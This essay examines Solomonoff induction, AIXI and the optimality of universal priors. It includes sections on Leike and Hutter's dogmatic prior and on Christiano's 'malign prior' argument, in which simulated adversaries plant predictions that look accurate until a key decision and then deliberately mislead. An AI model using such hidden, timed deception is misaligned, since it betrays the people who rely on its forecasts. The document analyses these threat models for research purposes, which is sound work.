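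The defence was that such a person makes only one mistake. After day X, the false hypothesis has no weight, and to keep making such mistakes, a person would have to start with an absurdly small weight on induction. By the usual bound for mixtures, the 99-to-1 mixture loses at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits more than Solomonoff's predictor.

The reply was that a single mistake can do irreversible harm. Suppose someone is 99% sure that everyone who ever lived will go to hell on 1 January 2050 unless he joins a monastery and cuts himself off from the world. He gives up his other plans, and once the date passes, he can't get those years back. His total regret in log loss is still under seven bits. The defender accepted that a person with something at stake also needs a prior that avoids harmful mistakes in particular.

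Hutter's general bound on the extra loss scales with the largest possible loss, so it doesn't avoid the problem. If one decision can lose B units, the bound becomes 2Bb + 2√(BLb). With B equal to a million and a source of complexity 100, the first term alone is about 139 million. The bound still holds, but it doesn't help someone who will face only a few thousand ordinary decisions and one disaster.

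The objection applies with full force when the stakes are very unequal or a choice is irreversible. An irreversible choice also violates Hutter's third assumption, because the action changes which outcomes are possible later. The objection matters little for a shopkeeper who orders bread every morning, because the stakes are similar each day and a bad order leaves her later options open. She can tolerate several hundred bad forecasts out of a million.

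Universal weights give some protection against hypotheses that the pattern will change on an arbitrary day. Specifying a day about 10,000 days away takes roughly 21 bits, so M gives a change on that day less than a millionth of the weight of the rule that nothing changes. But a one-in-a-million chance still dominates the decision if the possible harm is more than a million times the loss from taking a precaution. If losses are unbounded, no fixed penalty for complexity is large enough to prevent this.

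### An agent that never tests its fears

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) extended Solomonoff's theory to agents. Hutter's agent, AIXI, chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that take the actions so far and give probabilities for the next observation and reward. AIXI starts with a universal prior over these programs and chooses actions that maximise its expected future reward, giving less weight to rewards in the distant future.

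A passive forecaster's predictions don't affect the data she sees, but an agent's actions do. A bound on an agent's errors in predicting its own observations therefore doesn't limit how much reward it misses. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, but it may never learn the consequences of actions it avoids.

Leike and Hutter turn this gap into a proof in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They begin with an ordinary universal mixture ξ over environments and any computable policy π, such as "do nothing". They then define a new environment ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it zero reward forever. Since ν belongs to the model class, the combination

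ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is also a universal mixture. (The unused weight does no harm, because semimeasures can lose probability.)

With ε = 0.01, the threatening environment ν starts with about 99% of the weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so ν keeps that weight in the posterior. The agent therefore expects zero reward with probability 99% if it departs from π, and even a perfect outcome in the remaining 1% gives an expected value below 0.01. If it expects more than 0.01 from following π, it continues to do so and never discovers that the threat is false.

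Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The small change from ξ to ξ′ would add at most log 200, or 7.6 bits, to the regret in passive prediction, but it can determine an agent's behaviour for its whole lifetime. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI can keep following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right.

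This behavior depends on the agent caring about future rewards. An agent that cared only about its next reward would depart from π as soon as it was nearly certain that π's next guess was wrong, because it would be giving up almost no expected reward. The first reward it received for a correct guess would then refute ν. An agent that also cares about later rewards keeps following π, because π earns a steady one-third and ν predicts that departing would end all future rewards.

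The invariance theorem for prediction holds because a compiler of c bits adds at most c bits to the regret. Leike and Hutter write in their abstract that no such theorem is known for AIXI, and in their introduction that none can exist. Their construction supports the stronger claim, at least for a theorem that keeps an agent's reward nearly unchanged whenever the machines are close. Even an agent's score by its own theoretical standard, Legg–Hutter intelligence, depends on the machine. This score is a policy's expected reward across all computable environments, using universal weights. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some universal machine.

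Another construction makes the agent indifferent between its actions. Suppose an agent with two possible actions cares only about the next m steps. Every program on the new machine begins with m random bits, and the machine flips the agent's action at each step where the bit is 1. Averaged over these bits, the first m observations don't depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal. Every program is m bits longer on this machine, which would also make a prediction guarantee over m steps useless. The dogmatic prior is more worrying because it can cause harm with only a few extra bits.

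### Exploration and traps

An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. The agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value then tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses. But Leike and Hutter point out that the agent must sometimes take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

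The standard of success is also weaker than it seems, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap, a part of the environment that it cannot leave. If every action in the trap earns no reward, the agent's behaviour there is optimal because no other policy would do better.

No learning rule can avoid traps in general. Suppose one button leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. However the agent chooses, in at least one of the two possible worlds it has at least a 50% chance of pressing the bad button. In passive prediction, an agent that made the same mistake would see the right answer and guess correctly next time.

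Bayesian agents do much better when mistakes are never permanent. Leike and Hutter give the example of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent can always get back to any state it has left. If the agent's planning horizon grows without limit, a Bayes-optimal agent eventually does as well in these environments as one that knew the environment. The dogmatic argument fails here because none of these environments contains a hell the agent can't leave.

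Even without traps, an agent can make many errors when feedback is sparse. Chernov and colleagues describe a sequence that repeats one unknown symbol forever. The agent never sees the symbol and learns only whether its guess was right, so with 2^20 possible symbols it can make 1,048,575 errors before it finds the right one. A forecaster who saw the symbol once would know the rest of the sequence. The bound therefore grows like 2^K instead of K.

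Hutter showed that his universal agent makes at most about 2^K errors even on ordinary sequence prediction, where K is the length of the correct program in bits. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least one program no longer than the correct one, and there are about 2^K such programs. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he calls this bound rather weak and suspects that one proportional to K exists. He had been unable to construct a sequence on which the agent exceeded that smaller bound.

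Universal priors make sparse feedback especially troublesome because they contain many variants of the same program. A short program with room for a hard-coded string of n bits has 2^n variants. Each has a tiny weight, but together they have about as much weight as the short program would have alone, however large n is. If the string is the code to a lock, and the agent gets no reward until it enters the code, then 40 bits give about 1.1 trillion possible codes. Regret compares the agent with one that knows the true environment and therefore opens the lock at once. No learner can compete with that agent, so any regret bound that covers the whole family has to be very weak. In passive prediction, by contrast, learning 40 hard-coded bits adds only about 40 bits to the loss.

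One proposal is to compare the agent with a less informed rival. It splits the shortest description of an environment into a program and the data that the program reads, making the program as short as possible without lengthening the whole description by more than a constant. Hypotheses that share a program then count as one. If the environment contains a lock with a random code, the rival knows that there is a lock but also has to search for the code. This seems a fairer standard, since an agent can't be expected to know a random code in advance. The proposal assumes a prior without traps, so it doesn't solve that problem.

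### Reasoners inside the prior

The dogmatic prior requires a deliberately chosen machine. In his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more speculative argument that an ordinary universal prior could contain similar threats without anyone putting them there. Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). "Malign" means that some of the prior's hypotheses contain reasoners with an interest in misleading whoever uses it.

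In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth reconstructs the argument with two imaginary universes, Predictoria and Adversaria. Someone in Predictoria uses M to make important decisions. Adversaria has simple laws, and intelligent life evolves there and gains control of enormous computing power. Its inhabitants want to influence other universes, including ones they can never physically reach. So they run accurate simulations of decision-makers in places like Predictoria, and change what happens in the simulation just after an important decision.

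M's hypotheses include programs that simulate Adversaria and output the data that a simulated decision-maker receives. Such a program predicts as well as the correct program until the intervention, so the data cannot lower its relative weight before then. If the two have equal weight when the decision is made, M gives the false prediction a probability of about one half and loses about one bit when the true outcome arrives. The regret guarantee easily allows this loss, but a decision based on M's prediction may already have been disastrous.

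The argument depends on the dishonest programs not being much longer than the honest ones. Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, compares their lengths. An honest program contains Predictoria's laws of physics, its starting conditions, and a pointer to the place where the data appear. A dishonest one contains Adversaria's laws and starting conditions and a pointer to the right simulation. It doesn't have to describe the civilisation or its technology, because these develop when the program runs. Dai argues that if Adversaria has the same laws as Predictoria and runs a trillion simulations, the simulations could together outweigh the real Predictoria.

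Wyeth used to think that this couldn't be an attack, since a forecaster who really might be in a simulation should take the possibility seriously. He changed his mind because of the pointers. M has no built-in assumption that its data come from a thinking being or a computer, so a program that simulates the real universe has to single out a robot's camera from every star and dust cloud. The simulators care only about decision-makers, so their program already does much of that selection. Suppose the pointer in the real universe takes 150 bits, while Adversaria takes 100 extra bits to describe and its pointer takes 40. The Adversaria program is then 10 bits shorter and has about 1,000 times the weight. A person who knew that any predictor must be part of the world it predicts would not give the simulators this advantage. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Wyeth says only that describing Adversaria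 cannot take many more extra bits than its shorter pointer saves.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. Each of its requirements seems possible, but the argument needs all of them. Adversaria has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life without intelligence being written into its program, because a program that already defined intelligence could point directly to the predictor. It also has to produce that life fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they cannot reach, which Wyeth thinks may be a philosophical mistake. They need vast computing power and may have to coordinate with other civilisations trying the same thing. Predictoria should be computable and preferably simple, and its inhabitants must be able to work out what Adversaria's inhabitants want.

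The attack should also weaken over time. Important moments that a short program can pick out must become rarer, because there are only so many short programs, so Predictoria eventually learns that nobody is intervening. Dai answers that the simulators can abandon a simulation after intervening and start another from the current state of the real Predictoria, which keeps the simulations' total weight from falling. Wyeth replies that every such program still needs a pointer to the moment of intervention. But he concedes that complexity grows very slowly, so fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, particularly around important decisions.

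Some replies to his post address the other obstacles. One commenter suggests that Adversaria could choose easy targets, such as universes whose inhabitants pick a reference machine on which their own physics looks complicated. Another objects that a forecaster cannot infer what simulators want just from being in a simulation, since simulators could want anything. Wyeth answers that the simulators' values might still have regularities that push in a common direction, even if the simulators fail to coordinate.

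A third commenter proposes avoiding the problem with a better decision theory, since nobody gains by simulating an agent known to ignore such threats. The reply is that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory, and malign hypotheses just look like beliefs about the world. This reply seems right about false predictions, which mislead the agent whether or not it recognises a threat. The proposal works better against simulators who rely on the agent's wish to please them. Wyeth adds that threats can stay credible longer than promises, because an agent can see when a promise is broken, while a threat may be carried out only against those who disobey. The dogmatic prior survives for the same reason, since an agent that obeys its threat never tests it.

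One commenter prefers a mixture over programs of limited length and running time. He argues from the regret bound that this predictor behaves sanely, since its total error relative to any efficient program is bounded. His critic answers that a program with goals of its own can predict very well on average, stay far below the bound, and save its deliberate errors for the moments that matter. The critic is right about this, because the bound limits total log loss, and one confident false prediction can fit within it.

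Such programs may not actually gain enough weight to matter. A time limit would probably exclude programs that simulate whole universes, so a predictor that can be run may not have the problem in its original form. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Christiano raises a less exotic concern in *Better priors as a safety problem*, about predictors that people do build. He writes that training a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network need more data and generalise in ways its developers wouldn't endorse.

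## Is a universal predictor optimal or a fallback?

Calling M optimal can mean several things, some of which are also true of predictors nobody would want to use. The most informative claim is about the prior weights. A larger weight on a hypothesis gives a better regret bound, but the weights can't sum to more than one, so raising some means lowering others. Even so, the universal weights are at least as large as those of any prior in a very wide class, on every hypothesis at once, up to a constant factor.

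### The best bound, up to a constant

For rival priors that a short program can calculate, this follows from comparing M with a rival mixture. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* covers the wider class of all priors whose weights a computer can approach from below. If the hypotheses in M's class are numbered ν₁, ν₂ and so on, the universal weight of νᵢ is 2^−K(i), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that outputs i. A computer can list all the rival priors as w₁, w₂ and so on, where wⱼ(i) is the weight that the jth prior gives to νᵢ.

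The proof begins by mixing the priors in the same way that M mixes measures:

m(i) = Σⱼ 2^−K(j) wⱼ(i).

No term is negative, so m(i) ≥ 2^−K(j) wⱼ(i) for every rival prior wⱼ. The remaining step, that 2^−K(i) is at least a constant fraction of m(i), is the coding theorem.

To prove it, let a computer approximate all the values m(i) from below. Whenever its estimate for some i reaches a new power of two, 2^−k, it reserves an unused code word of k + 1 bits for i. If m(i) is 0.001, for example, the estimate eventually passes 2^−10, and i gets a code word of 11 bits. A code word of k + 1 bits uses up a share 2^−(k+1) of the available code space. All the code words for i together use at most

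½ × [m(i) + m(i)/2 + m(i)/4 + …] = m(i),

and the values m(i) sum to at most one, so the computer never runs out of space. The shortest code word for i has at most −log m(i) + 2 bits. A fixed program can decode it, so K(i) ≤ −log m(i) + c for some constant c. Combining the two steps gives

K(i) ≤ −log wⱼ(i) + K(j) + c.

The left side is the regret bound under the universal weights, and −log wⱼ(i) is the bound under the rival prior. The universal bound is therefore at most K(j) + c bits larger than the rival bound, whichever hypothesis is true.

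No prior with computable weights has this property. Given such a prior, a program can search for a hypothesis with a weight below 1/4, another with a weight below 1/16, another below 1/64, and so on. A rival prior that gives these hypotheses the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on improves their bounds by more than one, two and three bits, and the advantage grows without limit.

The theorem is less useful for choosing between particular priors, because K(j) is again a million bits for a prior that takes a million bits to describe. Swapping the universal weights of any finite number of hypotheses changes only the constant, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a sensible ordering of the first trillion hypotheses to a silly one.

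A better bound also doesn't imply better predictions. An example in the discussion under *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses two measures, ν₀ and ν₁, and their average, ν. A mixture that gives each of the three a weight of 1/3 has a bound of log 3, or 1.58 bits, relative to ν. But that mixture equals ½ν₀ + ½ν₁, which is ν itself, so its regret relative to ν is always zero.

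### Pareto optimality

A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor does at least as well under every source in the class and better under at least one. Hutter reports that Bayesian mixtures have this property. This is because a mixture minimizes the average expected loss across sources, weighted by its prior. A predictor that was no worse under any source and better under some would have a lower average, which is impossible.

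The argument for Pareto optimality works for any positive weights, so it also covers the machine that lengthens every ordinary program by 1,000 bits. Under log loss, Pareto optimality rules out even fewer predictors. A predictor that always gives probability 1/2 never learns anything, yet it is Pareto optimal because every different predictor has a higher expected log loss when the source is a fair coin. The same argument shows that every computable predictor is Pareto optimal among the computable measures. M is not Pareto optimal under log loss, because rescaling it lowers its loss on every sequence.

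Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every agent's policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. If a rival policy seems to improve on a policy π, there is a history after which the two choose different actions. Some environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't, so the rival does worse there. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer a universal predictor or agent to any other.

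### Success whenever a computable method succeeds

Reichenbach's defence of induction suggests a more demanding standard, that a method should succeed whenever success is possible. His candidate was the straight rule, which projects the observed frequency into the future and succeeds whenever the frequency has a limit. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the rule correctly gives a frequency of one half but never uses the alternation to predict the next digit. Sterkenburg thinks the defence didn't work for the straight rule but is more promising for a mixture over all computable predictors.

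Whether M meets the standard depends on how success is defined. One possible criterion is that M's probability for the right symbol approaches 1 whenever some computable predictor's does. M meets this criterion, although Sterkenburg warns that it is too much to ask of mixtures in general, and Ryabko and Hutter's example with squared step numbers shows how a mixture can fail. If a computable predictor's probability for the right symbol approaches 1, then from some step onwards it always gives the right symbol the highest probability. A program can therefore print the whole sequence by storing the symbols before that step and then following the predictor. This makes the sequence computable, and M converges on every computable sequence.

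M also meets the standard if success is measured by total log loss, but not if it is measured by the number of correct guesses, because on some sequences always guessing the same symbol is right more often than guessing the symbol to which M assigns the highest probability.

The claim also depends on what counts as a method. If methods have to be computable, Putnam's argument shows that M isn't one. A defender can follow Levin and widen the pool to every method whose probabilities a computer can approach from below, which then includes M. But no computer can approach M's predictions from below. The defender could still call M the best available compromise between universality and computability. Sterkenburg answers that one could equally say M fails on both counts, since nobody can compute its predictions and its pool is wider than the set of usable methods. He argues that if universality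 and computability are both real requirements, no universal method exists.

### The gold standard

Solomonoff accepted that his predictor was incomputable, but wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could still serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems". Rathmanner and Hutter go further and argue that universal induction essentially solves the problem of induction, much as classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning. They add that any useful computable approach to induction arguably approximates Solomonoff's.

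Rathmanner and Hutter don't think incomputability undermines this role, since many fields have ideals that nobody can reach. Searching every line of play to the end would give perfect chess, but no computer could finish the search, and chess programs do very well with shallow searches and rules of thumb. Quantum electrodynamics could in principle predict chemical reactions, but the exact calculations are too hard, so chemists use approximations. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, though people need many more. They argue that, in practice, an incomputable ideal is little different from a computable one that would take too long to compute.

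The analogy is good in one respect, since raising the limits on program length and running time brings a truncated mixture closer to M, just as a deeper search brings a chess program closer to perfect play. But nobody can find out what M would have predicted, whereas someone who solves a cube in 60 moves knows that 20 would have been enough, and chess players can check the theory against endings that computers have solved completely. Each reference machine also gives a different M, while chess has only one set of rules. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the optimality may be only asymptotic, and that other methods may do better on short sequences and specific problems.

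### What simplicity adds

The gold standard seems more attractive if M explains why simple theories deserve more trust. One argument for universal priors is meant to show this from weak assumptions. If some program generates our observations and we don't want to rule any out in advance, we have to give every program a positive probability. At most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed one. The same reasoning applies to any other threshold, so all sufficiently long programs must have tiny probabilities. Anyone who rules out no program therefore has to favour short programs over sufficiently long ones.

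This result is real, but it constrains the prior very little. The weights could increase with program length up to a million bits before starting to fall. We could also shuffle the weights among the programs at random, and the argument would still apply. It gives no reason to halve the weight for each extra bit, or to measure length in one programming language rather than another. Supporters of the argument tend to admit this, and they share the usual worries about large constants and incomputable sources. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that M had found the true process, because a false program can output the same observations. The supporters' best defence is that every other Bayesian method has similar problems, and few rivals are as precise.

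Sterkenburg makes a stronger objection. The proof that M is reliable uses only domination, and program length is only one way to choose the weights. He also points out that feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine is only one way to construct Solomonoff's predictors, since almost any other computable random source produces exactly the same class.

For example, suppose the input bits are ones 90% of the time. A program of ten ones then has a weight of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, while a shorter program of five zeros has a weight of 0.00001. The predictor still belongs to the same class and has the same kind of guarantee. The link between weight and shortness therefore depends on how we describe the predictor. Any predictor favours simple sequences in some sense, because there is always a code that gives short descriptions to the sequences to which the predictor assigns high probability.

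The best reply is that domination ensures only that the regret is finite, and the weights determine how large it can be. With 10,000 observations, it matters whether a plausible rival hypothesis has a weight of 2^−50 or 2^−50,000. The best-bound theorem shows that weights of 2^−K(i) are a good choice across the infinite list of hypotheses. But the theorem holds only up to a constant, so it can't justify preferring a particular simple theory to a particular complicated one. Sterkenburg's objection therefore seems right about Occam's razor as scientists use it, usually to compare a handful of theories. M provides a consistent way to apply a preference for short programs, but the preference needs another justification.

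### Does "approximate M" tell a forecaster what to do?

Engineers might still treat M as something to aim for. Sterkenburg objects that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal machine and finite limits. For example, some universal machine gives a one-bit code to the predictor that always assigns probability 1/2, and makes every other program longer than 10,000 bits. If we ignore programs longer than 10,000 bits, only that predictor remains. Saying that machine learning is moving towards M is therefore uninformative, because it would be true whatever methods the field had developed.

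He finds the advice to approximate M almost as empty. It doesn't specify which M to approximate or which approximations work better on limited data, and every computable approximation loses the universality that made M attractive. He argues that this leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. An argument for a particular machine would give more guidance, but it would amount to an argument for a particular inductive bias, an assumption that helps a learner in some circumstances and hurts in others. He thinks developers should study the biases of their methods directly.

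Sterkenburg's example is a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues set a neural network's parameters at random and recorded which Boolean functions it computed. Functions with short descriptions under a standard compression algorithm came up much more often. Sterkenburg finds this an interesting fact about those networks, but he doesn't think it helps to call their bias a stand-in for the universal prior. He thinks the useful question is which kinds of data suit that bias.

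A defender can answer that the objection works only if someone chooses the machine after seeing the method. Suppose she fixes an ordinary programming language first. "Always 1" is a very short program in any such language. After 1,000 ones in a row, the fair-coin predictor's regret relative to that program is 1,000 bits, while the KT estimator's is about 5.8, so KT is clearly the better approximation in this respect. Sterkenburg can correctly reply that the choice of language is itself a bias, but people can state that bias in advance and examine it.

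The theory supports including many hypotheses, and its regret bounds also limit how many bits a forecaster can lose relative to each one. She can therefore decide which hypotheses she would most regret having ignored, and how many bits she is willing to lose before she catches up with each. But these calculations work for any mixture, so she can use them without treating M as the ideal.

### M as a fallback

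On the fallback view, a forecaster includes a universal component M to limit the damage if their main prior P is wrong. P is detailed and largely determines the predictions while data are limited. If M has a weight of 1/16 in the mixture Q, Q's cumulative log loss is at most 0.093 bits more than P's and at most 4 bits more than M's.

Q is as optimal as M under the best-bound theorem, which ignores constants. Q's weights are at least 1/16 of the universal ones, so its bounds are at most 4 bits worse for every hypothesis. A defender of M therefore can't use this kind of optimality to argue against adding P. The two sides accept the same class of predictors but disagree about which member to use, and that choice matters mainly when there is little data.

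Some accounts sympathetic to universal induction come close to recommending the fallback view. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests that the shorter our record of observations, the more we should trust the priors that evolution gave us, since they may suit our universe better than Solomonoff's. Approximating Solomonoff induction may become more useful over long periods. This is only a guess, but it fits the fact that the regret bound is weak for short records.

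### Three decisions

**Should a forecaster override an expert's prior?** Hutter describes a way to derive a subjective prior from an objective one. A person writes down all her past experience, conditions the objective prior on it, and uses the resulting posterior as her new prior. If M is the standard of rationality, an expert's prior is sound to the extent that it matches M's posterior given her experience. But no expert can write down all her experience, and nobody could calculate that posterior even if she did.

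Suppose a doctor's diagnostic model takes 5,000 bits to describe and saves 0.3 bits per case compared with guessing. Over 300 yes-or-no cases, the model loses 210 bits and guessing loses 300. M's guarantee through the model is useless on so few cases, so M is only guaranteed to lose at most about 300 bits plus a constant. The hedged mixture loses at most 210.1 bits and still includes M as a fallback if the model turns out to be bad. It is better here to follow the fallback view, using the doctor's prior from the start and reducing its weight if its predictions fail.

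Someone trying to approximate M would use extra computing time to search through more and longer programs. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs, so a thousand times as much computing extends the search by only about ten bits. Someone who treats M as a fallback can compare the benefit of improving P with that of improving the base method. Suppose the same amount of computing could reduce P's total loss by 10 bits or the base method's by 100. If P has a one-in-sixteen chance of failing, improving P saves about 9.4 bits on average, and improving the base method saves about 6.3. Improving the base method becomes the better choice once P's chance of failure exceeds one in eleven, and that threshold is lower if P tends to fail when the stakes are highest.

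Some methods approximate M without brute-force search. Context tree weighting computes an enormous mixture efficiently, and training a neural network on varied data may improve both P and the base method. The comparison depends on how much the extra computing improves prediction in each case, which can't be determined from closeness to M alone.

Universal predictors disagree with each other on short records, so disagreeing with one of them isn't enough to show an error. That includes M, although someone whose probabilities differ from M's would seem to have made a mistake if M is the ideal.

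M's own predictions can look odd too. For example, its probability for a 0 after a run of ones jumps when the run's length has a short description. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this behaviour on the grounds that simple numbers often matter in nature and technology. They also note that people rarely know exactly how many observations they have made, and averaging over this uncertainty would smooth out the jumps. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on facts about the world, and a forecaster in a field where simple numbers have no special importance could reasonably disagree with M's predictions.

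Past losses are better evidence because they show that P predicted worse than a particular alternative, and the forecaster can see this without knowing what M would have predicted. If P starts with 15 times the weight of the base method and then falls 10 bits behind it, P's share of the posterior drops to about 1.4%. Similarly, if a 30-bit program reproduces a record on which P lost 400 bits, P has probably missed something.

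### No free lunch

Several theorems known as "no free lunch" theorems seem to rule out universal learning. In the best-known version, all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. For example, if all 2^n sequences of n bits count equally, the next symbol is a 0 as often as a 1 after any given past, so every rule for guessing it is right half the time. Under log loss, the fair-coin predictor has the lowest average loss, exactly one bit per symbol, and any predictor that learns from past symbols does worse.

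M's guarantee is compatible with this because it concerns regret on each sequence. No predictor can save 20 bits compared with the fair coin on more than one sequence in 2^20, since its probabilities would then sum to more than one. Almost all sequences therefore have no pattern that a predictor could exploit. On those sequences, M loses at most a constant number of bits more than the fair coin, which is small compared with the total loss on a long record, and it can save many bits on the rare sequences that have a pattern.

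Rathmanner and Hutter reject the assumption that all data sets are equally likely. They argue that after seeing only black ravens, it is absurd to think the next one is equally likely to be any colour. They are right that giving all sequences equal weight is far from neutral, since it means being certain that the source is a fair coin and that there is nothing to learn. The universal prior instead gives equal weight to all infinite streams of input bits, which makes simple patterns in the output much more likely. But giving equal weight to inputs instead of output sequences is also an assumption. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell explicitly stated the assumption behind learning, that a hypothesis which fits enough training examples will also fit new ones. As Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge, critics call this circular, because the evidence that such generalisation works is that it has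 worked before.

Another kind of no-free-lunch result doesn't depend on averaging over all data. Sterkenburg stresses that every learning algorithm succeeds in some circumstances and fails in others, so it always has an inductive bias. Putnam's argument shows this for computable sequence predictors. Sterkenburg adds that the exact results depend on the learning problem and the definition of success, and that sufficiently weak definitions allow free lunches. One such definition is low regret relative to a fixed pool of methods, which a computable mixture can achieve on every sequence.

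### Combining the methods people have

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz builds a defence of induction on this kind of success in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). He calls his approach meta-induction, because it applies induction to the track records of prediction methods. David Hume had argued that we can't justify induction by its past success without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Schurz argues that someone who combines the available methods according to their past success will, in the long run, do about as well as the best of them in any possible world. He doesn't claim this proves that induction will succeed, but he thinks it gives her a reason to use the combination. If ordinary induction has the best record so far, the combination will mostly follow it.

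Sterkenburg notes that the core results come from prediction with expert advice, the same theory that treats M as an aggregator of forecasts. Under the regret bound for mixtures, a mixture's total loss from any point on exceeds that of any method in it by at most −log of the method's current weight. If ordinary induction holds 99% of the weight, the mixture will lose at most 0.0145 bits more than ordinary induction over the entire future. This holds even if nature changes completely tomorrow, although both may then predict badly.

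Solomonoff's M combines every computable predictor and is therefore incomputable. Schurz's forecaster combines only the methods available to her, so she can run the combination. She can also add methods as people invent them. Suppose she reserves a weight of 1/[k(k + 1)] for the kth method and, until that method exists, treats it as a sleeping expert that copies the mixture's predictions. The weights sum to one, and the mixture's regret relative to the thousandth method, counted from the day it joins, is at most 20 bits.

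This scheme provides most of what the fallback view needs without requiring M, but its guarantee covers only methods that someone has proposed, and only from the time they join the mixture. If a short program could have predicted the data from the start but nobody thought of it, M would have lost only a limited number of bits more than that program, while the runnable mixture could fall behind until someone discovered it.
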